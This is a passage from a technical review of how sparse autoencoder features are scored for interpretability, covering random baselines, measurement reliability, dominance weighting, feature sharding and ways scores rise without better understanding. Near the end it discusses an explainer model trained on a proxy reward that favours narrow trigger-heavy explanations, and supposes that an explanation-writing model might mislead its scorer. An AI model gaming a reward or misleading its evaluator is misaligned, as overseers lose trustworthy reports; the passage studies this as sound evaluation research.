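More importantly, the encoder can still learn in both decoder baselines, and it determines when a feature fires, which is what explanation scores test. A dictionary with entirely random output vectors could still have a feature that fires on every mention of a deadline. High scores for such a dictionary show that the scores measure little about output vectors, so it is fair to criticize anyone who uses them to judge those vectors. The high scores don't show that random firing patterns are interpretable.

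The frozen encoder, the baseline that tests firing patterns, did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Since no score can exceed 1, at least two-thirds of its features must have scored 0.7 or more. The metric therefore distinguishes a learned encoder from a random one.

That 30% is still too high to be luck, because a score of 0.7 on 100 texts is four standard errors above guessing. Each feature in these dictionaries fires on about 0.2% of tokens on average, so even a random direction picks out only the few activations most closely aligned with it. Similar tokens have similar activations, so those few will sometimes have something in common. For example, Korznikov and colleagues show a baseline feature that responds to time expressions about future events and deadlines.

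Paulo and colleagues' untrained dictionary also had random encoder directions, but three-quarters of its features scored below 0.6. The results may differ because Korznikov and colleagues still trained the thresholds, which can make a random feature more selective. The two studies also used different models, explainers and texts.

### Dead salmon and real words

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares results like these to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should test each finding against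 explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

The advice is good, but the comparison with the salmon only partly fits. The salmon's responses were noise and would not have reappeared in a second scan, but a feature that fires on "tasks" in a random network will also fire on "tasks" in new texts, so the explanation "the word 'tasks'" is correct. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that a dictionary may be a faithful interpretation of the simple computation that a random network performs. The score does not show, however, that the network has learned anything.

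Both groups blame the metrics and do not conclude that dictionaries find nothing. Heap and colleagues say that dictionaries may capture information in trained networks that random networks lack, and their entropy results are evidence for this. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence against the dictionaries from artificial data, where they knew the true features. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 invented features, some common and some rare. Three of four dictionary designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The invented features occur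 independently of one another, unlike concepts in text, so these percentages may not hold for language models. But the experiment does show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

### Are plain neurons a fairer comparison?

A random baseline shows whether a score is meaningful. Someone deciding whether to train a dictionary also needs to know whether its features would score higher than the network's own neurons, which require no extra training.

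Comparing dictionary features with neurons makes most sense for dictionaries trained on MLP layers, because the residual stream has coordinates but no neurons. The experiments by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues both used the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained transformers pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where space is short, but not into MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, dictionaries could be useful for the residual stream but unnecessary for MLP neurons.

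Earlier results favoured dictionaries over neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that dictionary features scored significantly higher than neurons. Counting only the most active neurons on each token made the neurons easier to explain, but they still scored well below the dictionaries. The comparison is fairly controlled because both used the same pipeline, though the neurons' scores also depend on how well that pipeline suits them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 on a human rating scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

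In an audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages describe how many jobs the poles have, not how well explanations score, so it makes no sense to compare the 90% with a detection score of 0.74.

Cammarata acknowledges that the count also depends on which activations the auditor includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if the auditor includes only the strong activations, and arguably several if the auditor includes the weak ones too. Cammarata offers the number mainly as a rough guide.

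The companion study by Tigges and colleagues, on a different Qwen model, is closer to the usual scoring, but its judge reached 95% accuracy against random text, which is the easy version of the test. Agents that could run experiments wrote the neuron descriptions, whereas Paulo and colleagues' explainer only read a list of examples. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that neurons are easier to explain than dictionary features. The study also uses random directions as a baseline for the number of roles a neuron has, and a claim about "one main job" needs this kind of check.

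Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the J-lens to interpret what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still fire on several unrelated kinds of text and contribute only one concept each time, so this result is compatible with a poor score for a description of when the neuron fires.

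In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. These results don't depend on an explanation score, although automated descriptions helped select the neurons.

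Two studies bear on how many neurons someone would have to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and uses them to trace the parts of a network that produce particular behaviours. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata's essay, instead measures how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its overall loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

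The reply also includes its own baseline for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. These neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens they receive. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with k-means instead of the router in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. The reply does not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

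## Repeating the measurement and comparing whole dictionaries

Even a score that beats every random baseline can change when someone repeats the measurement. This matters most when researchers use scores to choose among the features of one dictionary or between two dictionaries.

### Stable differences and noise

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

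$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' long-run average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score over repeated measurements. If they are 0.02 and 0.06, the ICC is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and 0.75 or more is good. With these variances, if two features' long-run scores differ by one standard deviation (0.14), measuring each feature once would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

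A low ICC can mean that the test is noisy or that the features differ little in interpretability. If every feature in a dictionary were equally interpretable, the ICC would be 0 even with a very precise test, because all the variation in scores would be noise.

### Four changes to the pipeline

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues used the ICC to check four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They took about 250 features from a dictionary for layer 8 of Pythia-160M and about as many from one for layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

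- The corpus was the Pile (the mixed text on which both dictionaries were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- For each of five random draws, they picked ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning.

| Change | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
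|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

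Paraphrasing the explanations hardly changed their simulation and detection scores on the same texts, so the scorer was evidently responding to what the explanations mean. When the texts changed, simulation scores were not repeatable at all, and detection scores were only weakly repeatable.

Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have worked better with its own wording. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the Pythia figures for simulation and detection stayed close to 0.8 or above, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

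Fuzzing did badly even on paraphrases, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But their fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and scores that close to chance can't rank features reliably. Paulo and colleagues, using other models and prompts, had a median of about 0.76, so the poor result may reflect one version of fuzzing more than the method in general.

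### Why the draws disagreed so much

The average scores for each draw are odd:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The five simulation averages over the 239 Pythia features span 0.65, and the averages come in the same order for two unrelated models. If each feature had its own independent draw, luck would mostly cancel out and the averages would differ by a few hundredths. Each draw must have had something in common across features. Perhaps the same random numbers picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts.

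The ICC for draws counts such shared shifts as noise. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the simulation figures would still be poor without them, rising only from −0.02 to about 0.12 for Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 for Apertus.

The rest of the noise may come from calculating each score from very few data points. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but its published prompt specifies one number per text. If the score is a correlation over ten texts, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.33, and the actual scores within a draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35. OpenAI's original version correlated hundreds of tokens, so it could well be more repeatable.

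Detection has a similar problem. With ten activating and ten non-activating texts, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features in these draws. Averaging over more draws would help. For $k$ draws, the standard formula for the reliability of an average is

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

If the starting value is 0.18, five draws would give 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14. With Apertus's starting value of 0.07, reaching 0.75 would take 40 draws. A single test on a few hundred texts, such as the one Paulo and colleagues used, should do better than one on 20.

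### Which features come out on top

Researchers often score a dictionary to find its most interpretable features and then study or steer with those. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the ten highest-scoring features from different runs. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either list, and compared the result with the value expected from random lists:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

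With $k = 10$ and $N = 239$ features, the chance value of $J$ is 0.021. Two lists that share one feature have $J = 1/19$, or 0.053, so their lift, the ratio of $J$ to its chance value, is 2.5.

Between draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the top-ten lists from two draws overlapped no more than expected by chance. Detection had lifts of 2.09 and 0.99. Fuzzing did best, with 6.19 and 4.52, but even 6.19 means two lists share only two or three of their ten features. For paraphrases, detection had a lift of about 43, which corresponds to nine shared features out of ten.

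Shared shifts can't explain the low overlap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. The detection averages in the table above are almost identical from draw to draw, yet the features at the top keep changing, so checking only the average would make the measurement look more stable than it is.

### The same explanation with different scores

Checking whether the explainer writes similar explanations each time would not show whether simulation scores repeat, though it would take less compute than scoring again. Between draws, explanations of the same feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on Pythia and 0.88 on Apertus, but their simulation scores did not repeat.

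For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the explanation "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The other two explanations were nearly the same and scored 0.50 and −0.18. The detection score was 0.65 in all five draws. Since the explanation hardly changed, the differences in simulation score must come from the texts used to test it or from chance in the scorer's answers. Embedding the explanations can't reveal this, because the comparison doesn't include the texts.

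The similarities are also misleading because this embedding model can give high scores to very different explanations. For one Apertus feature, the explanations from the four corpora described titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive-voice constructions and assembly code, but their average similarity was still 0.81. A similarity of 0.88 is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

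A feature's score can also stay stable when its explanation changes. Explanations of another Apertus feature ranged from headings to assembly code, with simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82.

### When a difference between corpora is real

A change in score is not always an error. One Pythia feature responds to bacteria and diseases in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code. Such a feature could reasonably get different explanations and scores on Wikipedia and GitHub. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4. Both consist largely of general text, so specialised features account for that disagreement less convincingly.

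The study was also limited to one scorer, one layer of each model, and 100 to 267 features per condition, and it did not test every combination of changes. Van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for other scorers, layers or dictionary designs.

### How much of the variance comes from the dictionary?

They also scored three dictionary designs for each model: the standard one with a sparsity penalty, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. They then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance in scores. Design accounted for 0% to 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. For detection on Apertus, it accounted for 15% in the full results and 11% in the main text. The draw was the largest source of variance for simulation (50% and 47%) and purity (63% and 62%), and the corpus was the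 largest for detection (60% and 46%).

The main finding, that the four pipeline choices together outweigh design, is weaker than it sounds, because any four of five equally important sources would account for 80%. The shares also add up to about 100% without including the lasting differences between features, so they are shares of only part of the variance.

Noise that differs from feature to feature makes individual scores unreliable, but most of it cancels in an average over 250 features, unlike noise that shifts every score the same way. Detection had little of this shared noise between draws, so its averages may be usable for comparing dictionaries, even though its rankings of features are not usable.

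Other parts of the set-up can still move the average. These are four results for Apertus, all with Gemini Flash as explainer and scorer and the Pile as the corpus:

| Dictionary | Experiment | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Comparing designs | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Matryoshka | Comparing designs | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Standard | Comparing designs | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | Comparing explainers | 0.62 | 0.67 |

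In the first three rows, BatchTopK has the best detection score and the worst simulation score. Its detection lead over Matryoshka is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of all the Apertus effects as small. But in the last row, another run of the same BatchTopK dictionary scores almost exactly the same as Matryoshka, so the difference between two runs of one dictionary is as large as the difference between two designs.

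With around 250 features in each run, sampling luck can't explain a gap of 0.08. The runs may have used different rules for which features qualified. Detection scores varied three times as much between features in the first row as in the last, which would happen if many features in the first run had only one or two activating texts. In their corpus experiment, Van der Ben and colleagues accepted features with a single activating text. Requiring ten would have cut the number of Apertus features from 264 to 130.

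### What an unweighted average hides

Most studies score a dictionary by reporting the mean or median score of a random sample of its features. This gives a feature that is barely active as much weight as one that makes up a large part of almost every reconstruction.

Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

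Averaging a feature's dominance over many inputs gives its mean dominance. Suppose 10 of a dictionary's 100 features carry 70% of the activation and score 0.6, while the other 90 carry 30% and score 0.9. The unweighted average score is 0.87, but the average weighted by dominance is 0.69. The weighted average better reflects the scores of the features someone would encounter when using the dictionary to explain particular inputs.

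Real dictionaries are less extreme, but the imbalance is still considerable. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, supply 7.8% of the activation. In some dictionaries they supply more than 30%.

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang reported results for more than 600 dictionaries. They sorted each dictionary's features by dominance, sampled 20 from each quarter, and scored them by whether a judge could rank three texts by activation. The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% and the rest averaged 64.1%. That quarter scored lower than the rest in 65.2% of the dictionaries.

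The gap is only 2.3 percentage points. With equal weights, the average dictionary would score 63.5%, and giving all the weight to the dominant quarter would lower that only to 61.8%. A gap this small means little in a single dictionary, because asking 20 questions about each of 20 features leaves a standard error of at least 2.4 points for the dominant quarter alone. The evidence comes from the number of dictionaries with a deficit, since about half would have one by chance if there were no real difference. Many of the dictionaries were trained on the same model with slightly different settings, so they provide less evidence than 600 independent tests would.

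The gap also depends on the design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| Standard | 60.5% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% | 57.9% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | 59.5% |

Weighting can change which design looks better. TopK scores almost two points higher than the standard design overall but 1.3 points lower among dominant features. The designs were not all tested on the same mix of language models, so neither comparison shows which design is better.

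For Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries, the dominant features did slightly better than the rest, though not significantly. Zhang and Wang think the dictionaries' settings may explain this. The median Gated dictionary had 1,383 features active per token, more than the number of dimensions in the activations it was meant to simplify, so no feature could dominate much. In experiments on artificial data with controlled sparsity, dominant features did significantly worse in all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries, but in only 3 of the 15 Gated ones. Dominant features did better than the rest by 2.7 points in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries that Zhang and Wang trained themselves, and by 0.6 points in those for OPT-125M.

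The deficit for dominant features remained when Zhang and Wang allowed explanations longer than 15 words on 28 dictionaries, in case dominant features need more words to explain. It also remained on six dictionaries when they used a stronger explainer and judge than Mistral 7B, the small model that had filled both roles, and when they compared features that fire about equally often.

### Redundancy and sharding

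A dictionary can also score well if it splits one concept across several features. Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some redundant features write nearly the same direction into the reconstruction but fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, a dictionary might have no general feature for colour, but have one for colours in descriptions of clothing and another for colours at the start of a sentence. Someone tracing why the model produced a word would find only the shard that was active, and might conclude that clothing mattered when the model was using colour.

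Their example from a real dictionary is the pair described earlier, one feature for "the" and one for possessives. Zhang and Wang compared the effects of the two decoder vectors in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both vectors made the word "aim" more likely, raising its logit (the model's raw score for a word) by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. Their effects on the whole output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. One pair isn't enough to tell how common such pairs are, and Zhang and Wang did not run this test on all the other pairs that fire at largely separate places.

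Sharding, which splits one feature into several narrower ones, can raise a dictionary's average explanation score. A single feature that activates on all words that introduce a noun might get a vague explanation and score 0.7. If the dictionary splits that direction into three features, one for "the", one for possessives, and one for "this" and "that", each might score 0.95. The average rises although the dictionary represents no more directions than before. Feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of a general one's cases, can have the same effect.

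A larger dictionary can combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs only one active feature per object instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. All 15 features have simple explanations, and an average score would not show that the two dictionaries divide the same information differently.

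To see how real dictionaries differ, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, but these could replace one or more of its own features. The features of two dictionaries often don't match one-to-one, so researchers usually have to compare averages over different sets of features.

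### What to report when comparing two dictionaries

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before interpreting a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the scoring with several draws, then calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC) and the lift of the top features. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. None of the four metrics passed in the team's own draw experiment. The check suits someone choosing individual features, but it can be too strict for comparing averages. Detection, for example, failed the check even though its averages were steady.

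They also ask every paper to name the corpus and the explainer, say how many activating texts it used and how it chose them, give the number of draws, and report at least one measure of stability. A comparison between dictionaries also needs details such as the scorer, its prompt and how the test items were built. Chen found that a rule using only the layout of stored test items reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had done the scoring reached 0.838. Two dictionaries' scores could therefore differ just because their test items had different layouts.

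Papers should also report how many features they sampled from each dictionary and how many qualified for scoring. If requiring a minimum number of activating texts excludes half the features from one dictionary but only a tenth from the other, the averages describe different kinds of features. Reporting scores for each quarter of dominance and the number of redundant pairs would show whether a high average comes from features that matter little or from many versions of the same feature.

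Reconstruction quality should be reported alongside the interpretability score. Across 246 dictionaries from SAEBench, Zhang and Wang found a correlation of −0.66 between how well a dictionary preserved the model's predictions and its interpretability score, and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries. A new design could therefore score higher just by leaving out whatever is hard to explain.

One dictionary per design is also too few for a reliable comparison. Retraining with a different random seed changes which features appear, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features most likely to reappear have higher detection scores. Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect score. If the scores of two runs of the same design can differ by 0.02, a lead of 0.03 from one run of each design is weak evidence that one design is better.

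The most useful number is the difference between the two dictionaries on the same corpus and draw, repeated over several draws and training runs. Suppose one dictionary had Pythia's five simulation averages, from −0.12 to 0.52, and another scored 0.03 higher on every draw. The two sets of averages would overlap almost completely, but the difference on each draw would still show that the second dictionary scored higher. If the first dictionary were scored only on the third draw and the second only on the fifth, the worse dictionary would appear to score 0.61 higher.

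## How scores can rise without better understanding

Repeating a measurement shows how much a score varies by chance. It can't reveal a choice that raises the score every time, because every repeat includes the same choice. Most such choices involve no bad intent: someone keeps the explanation that did best, or skips features with too few examples to test. The table sorts them by who controls them:

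| Who controls it | How the score rises | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation writer | Keeping the best of many | Demonstrated | Score the winner on new texts |
| Explanation writer | Training the explainer on a score | Partly demonstrated | Use tests unlike the reward |
| Dictionary trainer | More features tied to single tokens | Demonstrated | Count these features separately |
| Dictionary trainer | More features, fewer active at once | Demonstrated | Measure which texts the features miss |
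| Dictionary trainer | Training towards a stand-in for interpretability | Possible | Compare ordinary reconstruction error |
| Evaluator | Leaving out rare features | Possible | Report how many the test excluded |
| Evaluator | Testing mainly on strong activations | Demonstrated | Report weak and strong texts separately |
| Evaluator | Choosing a favourable corpus | Possible | Choose the corpus before scoring |

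### Keeping the best of several explanations

Suppose a feature has ten equally good explanations, each with a true score of 0.75, and the test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about as much as a yes-or-no test on 20 texts would. The highest of the ten measured scores will average about 0.90, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score is therefore about 0.15 too high on average, compared with 0.06 for two explanations and 0.25 for 100.

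Selection does help if the explanations really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $t$ and the noise has one of $s$, then picking the best of ten gives, on average,

$$\text{real gain} = \frac{1.54\,t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{1.54\,s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

With $t = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$, the winner is 0.03 better than the average explanation, but its score is 0.17 higher.

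Choosing the explanation on one set of texts and reporting its score on another avoids inflating the score. Testing all ten explanations on the same texts keeps an easy batch from affecting the choice, since it raises every score, but one explanation can still score highest because it happens to suit those texts. PRISM's best-of-five scores for useless descriptions are inflated in this way.

### Training an explainer on activations

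He and colleagues made selection part of the training of SAEExplainer, the model with the low collision rate described earlier. They add a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations at a placeholder token, and first train the model to reproduce Neuronpedia's default explanations. The model then writes six candidate explanations for each of several thousand new features. A second language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

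$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t$$

Here $T_e$ is the set of texts written from explanation $e$, and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred answer, and one with a clearly lower reward becomes the rejected answer. Training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the rejected one. He and colleagues then repeat the process with the improved model.

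The reward depends only on the text with the highest activation, so an explanation whose texts produce activations of 0, 0, 0 and 12 scores higher than one whose texts all produce 8. The reward also doesn't account for texts that activate the feature but don't fit the explanation, so a description of one narrow case can get the full reward.

He and colleagues tested the finished explainer on 300 new features from each of two layers in three models. They compared it with Neuronpedia's default explanations, with explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and with Activation Oracles, a method that trains models to answer questions about activations. Each cell gives SAEExplainer's result first and the best alternative's second, in percent:

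| Model and layer | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 46.1 / 40.0 | 77.3 / 77.0 | 71.0 / 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 54.5 / 49.4 | 84.3 / 86.3 | 72.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 58.4 / 55.7 | 68.0 / 63.3 | 76.0 / 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 52.3 / 49.7 | 77.7 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 53.6 / 44.4 | 82.7 / 73.3 | 67.7 / 64.0 |
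| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 26.6 / 18.8 | 51.0 / 46.7 | 38.3 / 40.0 |

SAEExplainer leads in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions are the input score in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and the output score in layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B. Some of the leads are tiny. A lead of 0.3 points is a difference of one feature out of 300.

These gains mean less when the test closely resembles the reward used in training. Generative accuracy is very close to that reward. It tests whether texts written from an explanation activate the feature to more than half its recorded maximum. The test by He and colleagues used a different prompt from the one in training and features the explainer had not seen, which rules out memorised answers. But training and test both reward explanations that lead a language model to write activating texts.

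The input score is similar. A language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones, and the explanation passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. If the feature stays at zero on the unrelated texts, a single activating text is enough to pass. An explanation that is much too narrow would therefore do well on both tests.

The output score is the least similar to the reward. He and colleagues steer the network with the feature and with two random features, and a judge picks which of the three sets of output matches the explanation. Guessing is right 33% of the time, and neither method did much better than that in layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B. The lead of about 8 points in both layers of Gemma 2 9B is better evidence of a real improvement, because the reward doesn't involve steering. Some of that lead may come from the explainer's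 access to the decoder vector.

The first round of reward training on layer 15 of Llama raised generative accuracy by 26%, the input score by 20 points and the output score by only 5 points, so it helped most on the tests closest to the reward. SAEExplainer also led narrowly in the human test described earlier, which differed from the reward in that people chose between real texts.

In another experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten. Generative accuracy rose, but the output score fell. More candidates mean stronger selection for high activations, and they conclude that strictly optimizing for activation makes explanations less faithful to a feature's broader meaning. Three settings are too few to rule out luck, but this pattern would be expected if training improves the reward at the expense of what the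 reward is meant to measure.

Some of the generated texts activated a feature more strongly than any text in Neuronpedia's records. A feature for the Dart programming language had a recorded maximum activation of 80.6, and a generated text reached 135.5. For a feature that SAEExplainer described as film titles with the word "Hates", the figures were 3.0 and 12.4. He et al. say this confirms that their method goes beyond the limits of outside explanations.

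It does show that the explanations contain strong triggers. But the text for the second feature has three invented film titles containing "Hates" in one sentence, which is rare in ordinary text. An explanation can identify what activates a feature most strongly and still leave out most of what activates it in ordinary text. Testing the explanation on ordinary texts, from the weakest activations to the strongest, would reveal such omissions.

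The recorded maximum also comes from a limited sample of texts. For the "Hates" feature, half the recorded maximum is only 1.5, or 12% of what the generated text reached. This means generative accuracy is easiest to achieve on features whose strongest examples are missing from the sample.

The Dart explanation also includes file and class names that reappear in the generated text. A bare list of trigger words could earn a high reward in the same way. For features that respond to meaning, asking for texts that fit the explanation without reusing its words would show whether the explanation describes the feature.

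A model that writes explanations might itself mislead the scorer, which is one more reason for people to check some explanations against real texts.

### Dictionaries that are easier to describe

A dictionary can also score higher because its features are simpler. Features tied to a single token, such as "tasks", scored well even in random networks.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines which tokens get single-token features. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of single-token features respond to tokens between the 1,000th and the 10,000th most common, compared with 26.7% of features with several meanings. Only 5.7% of single-token features respond to the 1,000 most common tokens, such as "the" and "of".

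*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tests how far features depend on single tokens by running every possible token through the network on its own and counting the features that fire strongly. In larger dictionaries, fewer tokens activated each feature. The paper also introduces dictionaries that reconstruct single tokens separately, so that the features don't have to. In a blind comparison on GPT-2, these dictionaries' features were about as consistent as those of ordinary dictionaries, but noticeably more complex. A score that measures only consistency would not reflect this advantage.

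*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) counts high-level features separately from its average explanation score, so a high average from many easy features can't hide a lack of high-level ones. The score uses four activating and four non-activating passages per feature. It is the harmonic mean of the share of activating passages that fit the explanation and the share of non-activating passages that don't. An explanation that fits every passage scores 0, whereas balanced accuracy would give it 0.5.

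The dictionary's size and sparsity also affect explanation scores. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, explanation scores generally rose while feature absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. Having fewer active features per token also often raised explanation scores and worsened absorption.

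Sensitivity, the share of similar new texts that activate a feature, shows the same conflict. Tian and colleagues found that it was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token, even after accounting for how often features fire. So the changes that tend to raise explanation scores also make features miss more of the texts that seem to fit them. As an extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature at a time, which could reconstruct activations perfectly without giving any useful insight.

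Cunningham and colleagues found that their dictionaries outscored other decompositions even when the dictionaries had fewer features than the network had dimensions, so size does not fully explain their higher scores.

A comparison between designs can also depend on what researchers hold equal. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 Small with SAEs trained to preserve the network's output. The second type scored higher in two of three layers when both types damaged the network's predictions about equally, but there was no difference when they had similar numbers of active features. The higher scores may therefore come from sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several levels of sparsity, from 20 to 200 active features, alongside directly comparable baselines.

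Sparsity may also explain part of the weak link between explanation scores and steering. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 across 90 dictionaries. When they compared only dictionaries with similar numbers of active features, the correlation averaged 0.17, and the confidence interval included zero.

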